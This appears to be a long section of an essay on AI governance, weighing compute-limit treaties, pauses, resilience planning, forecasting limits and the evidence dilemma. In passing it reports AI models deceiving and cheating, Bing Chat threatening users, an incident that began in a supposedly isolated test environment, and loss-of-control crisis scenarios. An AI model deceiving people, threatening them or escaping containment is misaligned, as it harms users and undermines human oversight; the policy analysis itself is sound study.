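Compute limits have a practical advantage because inspectors can count operations more easily than they can measure danger. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many. The treaty would also require monitoring of runs above 10²² operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a week.

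A fixed limit loosens as algorithmic efficiency improves, because the same number of operations buys a better model. Cunningham and colleagues worked with a threefold gain each year, though some estimates on their list are much higher. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a limit *C* will, after *t* years, allow a model that would have taken

$$C \times g^{\,t}$$

operations when the limit began. The table shows how many times looser the limit becomes.

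| Years | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 60 million |

Anyone could legally train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 after a year at the threefold rate, or after a little over seven months at the sixfold rate. A model that initially needed a hundred times the limit would become legal to train after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or 2.6 years at the sixfold rate.

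The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Yudkowsky wants this, and the draft treaty lets its technical body adjust the thresholds. To keep the limit equally strict, the body would have to cut it by two-thirds each year at the threefold rate, or by five-sixths at the sixfold rate. After the same 4.2 or 2.6 years, the limit would fall to 10²² operations. A developer who wanted to break the limit within a week would need more than 1,600 H100 chips at the start but only 17 by then, and inspectors would have a much harder time finding so few.

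If efficiency tripled every year for the thirty years that Yudkowsky thinks safety might take, the limit would have to fall to about five billion operations, which a phone can do in well under a second. Efficiency surely can't improve that much, but nobody knows where the gains would stop. So anyone who proposes a decades-long compute limit must assume either that the gains will run out fairly soon or that governments can stop the research behind them.

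The draft treaty therefore also restricts research, as does the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), which combines a compute threshold with monitored data centres. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors can only check the chips they know about. AI models could do forbidden research on a fairly small number of hidden chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored nearly all of the relevant clusters.

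These figures probably overstate how fast a limit would loosen, because researchers achieved the threefold gain while their budgets for experiments were growing. The lowest estimate on Cunningham's list, 1.5-fold a year, comes from small-scale training, which may be a better guide to progress under a strict limit. At that rate, the limit would loosen a hundredfold in about eleven years.

A limit on training compute still delays dangerous capabilities, even if it loosens as algorithms become more efficient. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. Suppose that compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency grows threefold a year, and a dangerous capability is five years away. If governments froze training runs at today's largest size, developers would have to rely on efficiency alone, and the capability would be about twelve years away.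 If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, and the capability were still five years away without a freeze, it would be about nine years away with one.

Compute also predicts danger less well when developers can improve a model after its main training run or let it work for longer on each task. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* proposed letting people keep running existing models, on the grounds that these "are not catastrophically dangerous". The following month, OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks. The plan does say that inspectors would also have to monitor how people run models if catastrophically dangerous ones came to exist.

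### What a fixed period buys

The 2023 letter called for developers and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols that would ensure AI systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That assumes the work takes about half a year. Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the work could take at least thirty years, about half as long as AI research had existed. His estimate is about sixty times the letter's minimum, and neither figure comes with a list of tasks from which we could work out the time.

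Amodei objects to the letter because he thinks developers in 2023 had nothing useful to do with the extra time. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would, he says, have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models, however, offer an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

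This is a good argument about alignment research, but the letter also asked for regulators, auditing and liability rules, which didn't depend on having better models to study. Six months was too short to put those in place. New York's RAISE Act, a single state law, takes effect 45 months after the letter, so the pause would have covered about 13% of that time.

Amodei's waiting period is based on a forecast about the research loop. In the earlier worked example, capability reaches 56 times its starting level after two and a half years. If only models at least 90 days old may contribute to the speed-up, capability reaches that level about five months later than it would otherwise. It also no longer becomes infinite at a fixed date, because the growth rate depends on what models could do three months earlier.

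But the growth rate keeps rising, and after three years it is nearly six times what it was at the start. This supports both Amodei, who compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, and one of his critics. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says that nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating". A fixed wait also becomes less useful as the loop speeds up, because more progress happens in each 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, but it would have to notice the speedup in time.

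### How a ban could end

Under several of the proposals, the pause would last until someone shows that superintelligence is safe. Their supporters have to assume that people can show this without building it.

There are two ways researchers might learn to predict how a superintelligent system would behave. They could develop a theory good enough to predict it in advance, as engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will hold before anyone drives across. Yudkowsky thinks this would take new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI from today's models, which he describes as "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers. Researchers could also study weaker systems and infer how stronger ones would behave. Most of these proposals would permit this, since they leave existing models in use.

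Amodei's own comparison can be used to object to the second way. If the models of 2023 were like bacteria compared with those of 2026, then today's models may be like bacteria compared with a superintelligence. He could answer that current models already deceive and cheat, so researchers can at least practise on the right kinds of misbehaviour. But nobody can test beforehand whether a method that works on current models would still work on a system that understands the method better than its inventors do.

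If neither way works, the condition is never met and the ban is permanent. People who are convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone can accept that. But those who signed the 2025 statement because they were unsure may have thought they were asking for a delay, so a permanent ban should trouble them.

A ban that covers only superintelligence also needs a way to tell when a developer is about to build it. The Sanders–Casar bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A developer might find out only after training a model that it meets this definition. If critical lines are as hard to see as Yudkowsky thinks, the law would have to stop developers well short of them. MIRI's draft treaty does this by limiting training compute to less than the best models of 2025 needed.

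### Catching up afterwards

One of the main objections to a pause is that progress would speed up when it ended. The 2023 letter called on developers to stop training larger models, but not on chip makers to stop making chips or researchers to stop looking for better methods. If compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency threefold each year, six months of saved-up chips and ideas would make the first training run after the pause about 3.7 times as powerful as the last one before it. Capability would return to its old trend in one jump.

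Capability thresholds don't work when capabilities jump like that, so someone who holds the trend framing could reasonably oppose a short pause on safety grounds. If developers catch up completely after the pause, the same models will arrive on the same date as they would have without it, but people will have had fewer weaker models to learn from first.

Supporters can reply that catching up takes time. Developers learn from building each model, and a company that skipped a generation would have to learn two generations' lessons at once. Investors would probably also buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for training. A government could raise the limit in steps when the pause ends, with tests at each step.

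The hardwired pause would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models, so no large new stock of them would be waiting after ten years. But researchers could still develop better methods, and if these tripled efficiency every year, the old chips would be tens of thousands of times as effective by the end of the pause. The longer a pause lasts, the more its supporters need either limits on research or a slow, controlled restart.

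### Rivals who keep going

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), all AI companies might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. When Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks in November, Amodei called the delay "very substantial". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of such a lead, so a company or country that paused alone for a year would probably lose it.

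The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the winner survives to benefit from winning. Yudkowsky predicts that whoever finishes first will die along with everyone else, so he says that the technology "can have no true owner". If he is right, no government that understood this would want to win, but every major government would have to believe him for the race to stop.

Governments did not agree to a pause in the autumn of 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from the governance of AI. Yudkowsky doesn't expect governments to adopt his plan either, which would require allied countries to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

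American law could change sooner than the treaties. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so a bill Trump opposed would need the support of at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 40 Republican representatives.

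If governments did agree to a pause or halt, they could probably track new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. This makes an agreement more enforceable than sceptics often assume, at least while dangerous training still needs many chips. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find.

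### Lost benefits and bad timing

A pause would also delay whatever good AI can do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a year's delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

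That threshold is low for anyone who takes extinction seriously, but some pauses might not meet it. A six-month pause might hardly reduce the risk if development then caught up completely. The benefits that a pause would forgo are also a forecast, and no more certain than the danger. Most proposals would let people keep using existing models, so the only loss would be what newer models could have added.

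Others worry that a pause will come too early. If a government can persuade the public to accept only six months, it should choose the six months in which developers can learn most, and by Amodei's account those were not in 2023. A false alarm may also make people less willing to pause again. This objection is much weaker against an indefinite pause, because starting early gives up some of AI's benefits but doesn't use up the time available for safety work.

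Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act without "waiting for another warning shot". That is right if the next failure could be the final one. If several more recoverable accidents are likely to come first, waiting has some value, because each would make it clearer what a pause has to prevent. The July incident persuaded Amodei, who had opposed earlier calls to slow down.

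### The case without the forecast

Ignorance is the only one of the four premises that doesn't depend on a prediction, but it gives no basis for choosing when a pause should begin or end. Nobody could say in 2023 where AI development becomes dangerous, and that is still true. If that ignorance is enough to justify a pause, it justified one in 2023 and still does. Anyone who wants a pause to start at a particular time needs a further reason for choosing that time.

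Someone who has considerable doubt about Yudkowsky's forecast of near-certain extinction can still support a long ban. Even a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 million lives, without counting future generations. But military enforcement is harder to justify under such doubt. A government that was sure an illegal data centre would kill everyone could justify bombing it at some risk of nuclear war, while one that put the chance at 1% would have to weigh that danger against the risk of war.

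There is less reason to stop this year if timelines are not short. The waiting period for new models would have little purpose if AI does not speed up AI research, though 90 days per model is a fairly minor delay to accept as a precaution.

Preparing to pause depends least on these forecasts. The Pacing the Frontier letter argues that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop. The letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace (Fortune, 2026). *The Closing Window* sets a similar goal of keeping major governments able to impose restrictions if they come to believe that further development is too dangerous.

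Experts who expect doom, experts who aren't sure, and people who expect to need a pause only in 2040 can all want this. But the preparations have drawbacks. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A system that tracks every large cluster of chips would give those officials considerable power even if they never ordered a pause.

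The case for preparing now instead of later also depends on a modest forecast that the option to pause or halt development will become harder to create as developers need fewer chips. If efficiency triples every year, work that today takes a cluster of 1,600 chips, which inspectors might find, will take only 16 in a little over four years. Negotiating and building an inspection system could easily take that long.

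## Resilience as the alternative to prediction

Someone who distrusts all forecasts about AI can call for *resilience* instead of a pause. Resilience is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to absorb and recover from unpredicted shocks. A hospital with its own generator keeps working through a power cut, even if its managers did not foresee the storm, cyberattack or construction accident that caused it.

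The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent advocates of this approach. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect organisations to adopt even very capable systems slowly, so AI's effects would take decades to spread and society would have time to adapt. They prefer resilience to restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because depending on a few systems creates single points of failure.

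The claim that adoption will be slow is itself a forecast, so a government that distrusts forecasts can't rely on it heavily. But Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that doesn't depend on the speed of adoption. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI well enough for a government to act on the number.

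### Where the numbers come from

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. The estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers count as similar, but it is still good enough for selling insurance. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

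A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and physicists can calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

The remaining basis for prediction is personal judgement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people trained in forecasting methods) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

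| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

Track records can't settle who is right either. Suppose that one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. She would be badly wrong about one-in-a-million risks, but her record would hardly show it. Call her minimum ε. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only a share ε of events. On those events, the gap between their average logarithmic scores (a standard measure of accuracy) is also around ε, so over all events it is around ε². Luck adds an error to the average of *N* scores that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.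 To detect the gap, we therefore need roughly

$$N > \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}$$

forecasts. With ε at 0.01, that is a hundred million. With the Brier score, another common measure, it is about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. In addition, the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high.

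### What a government should do without the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that restrictions would probably make extinction more likely, as the essay also claims. The reader accepted that a policy should have to help if the risk is low, but asked why it shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

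This reply seems right. A government that gives equal weight to risk estimates of 0.01% and 10% gets an average of about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that equal weights are arbitrary. They are, but a government that treats the risk as negligible puts all the weight on the low estimate, which is also arbitrary.

Their better defence concerns the burden of proof. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates of the risk. The precautionary principle puts the burden on developers instead. Both rules determine which side loses when neither can prove its case, but they don't change the risk itself.

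Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom can't show. Resilience measures have a practical advantage here because they can be tested. For example, a hospital can run its generator every month, and ordinary power cuts will show whether it works.

### Britain's influenza plans

From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped the UK's national risk register. The planners were right that a pandemic could come, but they did not prepare for infected people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) say in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this gap made the response ineffective.

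A plan to find and isolate sick people fails when many of those spreading the disease feel well, but the ability to test huge numbers of people quickly would have helped against either virus. Governments should therefore plan for what they must be able to do, since the details of the expected disaster may be wrong. Forecasting still has some use, because a country that expected no pandemic would hardly have been better prepared.

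The same thing can happen with a whole set of forecasts. Of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners used in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities the planners thought they needed.

Britain's process also has a cut-off. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. Even that fairly sceptical estimate is above the minimum probability, but the two-year limit could still exclude the risk.

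### Planning for capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way to prepare for AI crises without ranking them by likelihood, and tested it in a small pilot published in August 2026. They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

Within each class, the team chose scenarios that were as different as possible. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether a few actors or many had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination. When more than one fit, they chose the more severe. The paper gives the size of the resulting library as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

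The team then listed 65 capabilities a government might need in a crisis, each combining an action and a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. For each capability in each scenario, the raters judged whether it would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored how much it would help and how much harm it would do to others.

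A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it cares about. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Rule | What a capability must do to pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at only financial and operational cost |
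| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, in existential scenarios only |

Two kinds of coordination, mobilising a country's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most of these rules. If that result holds, governments that disagree about the risk could still agree on what to do first. But under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment passed in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

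This pattern isn't surprising. A list of emergency phone numbers is useful in nearly every disaster and a fire engine mainly in fires, but the list can't put out a fire. The rating method may also have favoured coordination, because the raters assumed that whatever a capability hands its work on to would already exist. They therefore scored coordination as if there were already something to coordinate.

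The authors rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and say they hold the ranking "lightly". They call the choice of scenarios a design decision, and another team would have chosen differently. The method isn't neutral even without probabilities, because a library with more scenarios of one kind gives that kind more weight. It also doesn't establish when a government should invest or which capabilities the government already has.

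Another reason for caution is that Mengesha had argued before the pilot that safety policies neglect coordination, and his four co-authors did the rating. An independent panel should repeat the exercise before a government relies on it.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, which is discouraging if the finding holds. The response would fail if any one of the 12 was missing. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. Even at 99% each, the response would fail about one time in nine.

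### Cyber defence, biosecurity and incident response

The pilot suggests that governments are better placed to handle some AI crises than others. Mengesha and colleagues compared the response each scenario required with what a competent government could improvise. The shortfall was 36% for cyberattacks and 38% for biological attacks, but 57% for concentration of power and 62% for loss of control. These figures are judgements about a hypothetical government, and nobody has checked them against a real country's hospitals or laboratories.

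Cyber defence has the clearest evidence of the cost of failure. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites an official estimate that the 2017 WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. AI can help defenders find flaws in their software, but this makes people safer only if someone fixes the flaws and users install the fixes before attackers find the same flaws.

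Some biosecurity defences, such as mass testing, work against a range of diseases, whether they come from nature, a laboratory leak or an attacker with an AI adviser. Limits on who can order synthetic DNA are more specialised, but they don't depend on knowing which AI model the attacker used. The pilot's 38% is weak evidence that existing health institutions would cover some of the need, but it doesn't show that they improved in 2025 or 2026.

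Governments have made some progress on incident response on paper. In 2025, Britain supplemented its ranking of risks with an assessment of what the government can do in an emergency. The 2026 round covered all 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, included a team that tried to find weaknesses. But no department is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require. California has had a law on reporting serious AI incidents since January 2026, but Mengesha and colleagues object that such laws depend on an authority that can act on the reports.

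Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check beforehand which companies and foreign regulators it would need to call. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and the COVID pandemic, people built these networks of contacts only after the crisis had begun. Mengesha and colleagues describe both steps as roughly budget-neutral, but they don't estimate the cost of either step or of the more expensive capabilities on their list.

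### Defences that fail together

Having many defences helps much less if one event can defeat them all. Suppose a bank has three safeguards against fraud, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of attempts. Now suppose 5% of attempts exploit a weakness the safeguards share, such as a flaw in an AI model that all three use, and their other failures are independent. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but all three now fail together in about 5% of attempts, 50 times as often. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce that rate.

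In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023), the legal scholar Noam Kolt proposes five principles for governing AI. He wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm, use varied strategies whose failures are uncorrelated, choose forms of oversight that still work as AI spreads, keep testing new rules, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Kolt would add variety by regulating chip makers, cloud companies, developers and users, and by having several regulators instead of one. Having several regulators would help less if they all relied on the same company's test results, because their independence depends on where they get their information as well as on who employs them.

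Under his principle of experimentation, a defence can be tested without waiting for a disaster. A government could pay people to find flaws in important AI systems, then secretly plant some flaws and count how many of those they report, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. His principle of scalability rules out some popular safeguards, such as having a person review every automated decision, which becomes unaffordable when systems make millions of them.

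Kolt puts anticipation first on his list about black swans, but he is mostly asking for better information, through tests, compulsory disclosure and protection for whistleblowers. He also thinks some harms need prevention because nothing, including compensation, could make up for them. He imagines attackers who exploit a flaw in the AI systems that run air traffic, kill as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set off a war.

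### Where recovery ends

Kolt's example suggests that resilience has a more basic condition, that enough people and institutions survive the shock to rebuild. They also need time to act, for example to connect spare transformers before hospitals run out of fuel. If a shock spreads worldwide within hours, there may be no unaffected countries left to send help.

Taleb coined the word *antifragile* for things that gain from stress, as muscles do from exercise. A robust system withstands a shock, a resilient one returns to its former state, and an antifragile one ends up stronger. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI safety should aim for antifragility, because passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence of how a system will handle attacks nobody has invented yet.

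They measure progress by a gap between two plans:

$$\Delta(t) = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t)$$

Here $V(\pi^*)$ is how well the best possible plan would do in the real world, and $V(\pi_t)$ is how well people do at time *t* with the plan that looks best to them. The gap between them comes from people's mistaken beliefs about the world. The system is antifragile if the average gap shrinks over time because people learn from failures, and fragile if the gap grows.

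Jin and Lee also claim that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. Their proof shows that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, someone could hold beliefs that make a disastrous plan look best. Such mistakes are therefore possible, but the proof doesn't establish how often people make them.

Jin and Lee advise causing small failures on purpose, in simulations or isolated settings, and learning from them. OpenAI's July incident shows the risk in this, because it began in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Jin and Lee acknowledge that the approach may not work where catastrophic mistakes are too rare to learn from or where attackers adapt faster than defenders. It also can't work for ruin, because nobody would be left to apply the lessons.

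This divides people who share the black-swan view. They agree that nobody can foresee the catastrophe, but those who expect to recover from it will invest in spare capacity, while those who think it could be final will demand that nobody take the risk. Taleb has consistently argued for both, because he welcomes small harms but wants to forbid those that could end everything. The disagreement about AI is therefore over how large the worst surprise could be, which people can't settle by agreeing to distrust forecasts.

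The pilot's results fit this division. The only rated capabilities needed in existential scenarios but not in less severe ones were ways to cut off computing power, models, their deployment or the infrastructure they run on. These capabilities stop a disaster before it is complete, so they are more like a pause than a stock of spare parts.

### When resilience itself wears away

Small shocks can use up a society's resilience. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual picture of a sudden AI takeover with an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

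Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to hackers, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what has happened. Riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

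Kasirzadeh says a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the trigger in her scenario is a blackout across three continents, which is not modest. A smaller trigger would make the scenario more convincing. The weakness before the attack still matters a great deal, because a country whose people mostly believe their government's instructions could recover from two weeks without power and payments, while the world she describes might not.

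For example, suppose a society can survive a shock of up to 100 units. Each small crisis uses up 10 units of this capacity, and the society rebuilds one unit a month. If crises come once a year, it recovers fully each time. If they come every eight months, it loses a net two units per crisis, and after 25 crises, or about 17 years, its capacity is down to 50. A shock of 60 would then destroy it, though it could have survived that shock at the start.

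In the model, recovery continues at the same speed, but Bales gives reasons why it might slow down. Repeated disasters can leave people defeatist and institutions less able to function, which researchers call disaster fatigue. Dealing with one crisis takes staff and money from the next, as COVID did in British hospitals. Rich people may not notice the decline because they can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to do so. Bales deliberately leaves out the ways AI could strengthen institutions, and presents this decline as a danger worth studying rather than the most likely future.

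Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by pointing out that today's world is much more interconnected, so a failure in one place spreads quickly. But the same connections also bring food, engineers and vaccines to places that need them. Whether they do more harm than good probably depends on how many places are in trouble at once.

If Kasirzadeh is right, letting small failures happen in order to learn from them is good policy only as long as society recovers from each one before the next, and someone would have to track whether it does. She proposes separate monitoring bodies for different sectors that share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She does not specify which signals would show that a collapse is near. One candidate is the slower recovery that precedes some tipping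 points. A health service could record how many days its hospitals took after each attack to return to their normal number of operations. A steady rise would be a reason to worry even if every attack had been small.

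## How AI policy camps choose between predictability and surprise

Supporters of thresholds, pauses and resilience all justify their policies by what people can know about AI in advance. They may have chosen their policies for that reason, but someone who already wants a policy, perhaps because they distrust AI companies or hope AI will help cure a disease, can also pick the view of the future that supports it.

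People who base a policy on a framing should change the policy when evidence undermines the framing, and they should hold forecasts they like to the same standard as forecasts they dislike. Their record on both is mixed.

### What each camp thinks people can know

| Camp | Knowable in advance | Not knowable in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of thresholds | Whether a model is close to a dangerous ability | The date when a model will have it |
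| Advocates of a pause | For some, that superintelligence would kill everyone; for others, only that nobody understands these systems | Where the danger begins |
| Advocates of resilience | What a society needs in most crises | The cause of the next crisis, and its probability |
| Those who want evidence first | Harms that researchers have observed or measured | Harms without precedent |
| Opponents of any slowdown | The cost of falling behind | Whether restrictions would prevent a disaster |

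The camp that wants evidence before regulation became prominent in 2024, during the dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill on extreme risks from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects similar statements. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until people understood AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of earlier computer systems.

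Casper and his co-authors warn against treating this camp as a single bloc. The AI policy newsletter Transformer pointed out that Newsom himself said California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

Opponents of a slowdown often say little about whether AI is dangerous. President Trump's reply to Amodei in September 2026, "whoever wins AI wins", is also a forecast that the leader's advantage will be large and lasting. Someone could believe it under any of the three framings if they also believe that a catastrophe is unlikely or that a slowdown wouldn't prevent one.

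### The evidence dilemma

AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the *evidence dilemma* in the *International AI Safety Report*.

How much evidence is enough depends on the cost of acting needlessly and the cost of waiting when the danger is real. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year, and there is a chance *p* that the danger it prevents is real. If it is, going without the safeguard costs $20 billion a year on average. Researchers need two years to find out whether the danger is real. Acting now costs $2 billion over those two years, while waiting has an expected cost of $40 billion × *p*, so acting now is better if *p* is above 5%.

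Now suppose that a needless safeguard would stay in force for ten years because nobody gets round to repealing it. Acting early then wastes $10 billion if the danger isn't real, and the break-even point is

$$40p = 2p + 10(1-p), \qquad p \approx 21\%$$

Both governments face the same danger, but the second needs a probability about four times as high before it acts. Weaker evidence can therefore justify a law that expires unless legislators renew it.

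The harm from waiting also depends on how fast AI improves. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Waiting two years for a study would do little harm if progress stops, but if progress accelerates, the study may describe models that nobody uses any more.

The example also assumes that waiting produces the evidence, which Casper and colleagues dispute. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers couldn't learn from the case. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and technology companies have funded or employed most academic computer scientists at some point. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI rules to help people find and study risks,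 and list 15 objectives for such rules.

There can also be evidence of a risk before anyone has observed harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial tests (in which people try to make a system fail) and historical experience as evidence, and draws on the history of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. By that definition, a test in which a model breaks into a well-defended system is evidence even if no criminal has done the same.

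### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Governments can shorten the wait by deciding in advance what they would do with the evidence. Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues (2024) made this their main proposal in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They hold that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence of the risks. They suggest a blueprint of candidate responses to conditions that may arise, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about how likely AI is to cause large cyberattacks could still agree on what to do if it became able to cause them.

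The Transformer article notes that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. But a government could use the blueprint to bind a whole industry, and its conditions include harm as well as capability. A rule triggered by a capability can work before anyone is hurt, but it needs good tests and steady enough progress. A rule triggered by harm needs neither, but it is useless if the first serious harm is irreversible.

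The paper sets four milestones for later work: a list of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible interventions, and the blueprint. Casper and colleagues find these too vague to guide anyone, since existing work arguably meets the first one already. They also object that five of the paper's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

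Undisclosed ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The paper does call for action. Its authors expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future, so it asks for more transparency, a possible registry of capable models and an early-warning system. A larger group returned to the subject in July 2025 with *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in *Science*. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* concedes that "striking divides" among AI researchers will make consensus difficult.

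A blueprint also needs legal force before the condition arises. The Transformer article considers a government that waits until a model crosses a tripwire and then needs 24 months to pass a law. Over those months, time horizons would grow about 300-fold on METR's fast trend and 13-fold on its slow one. Either way, the law would apply to models very different from the one that prompted it.

### Why experts disagree about the risk

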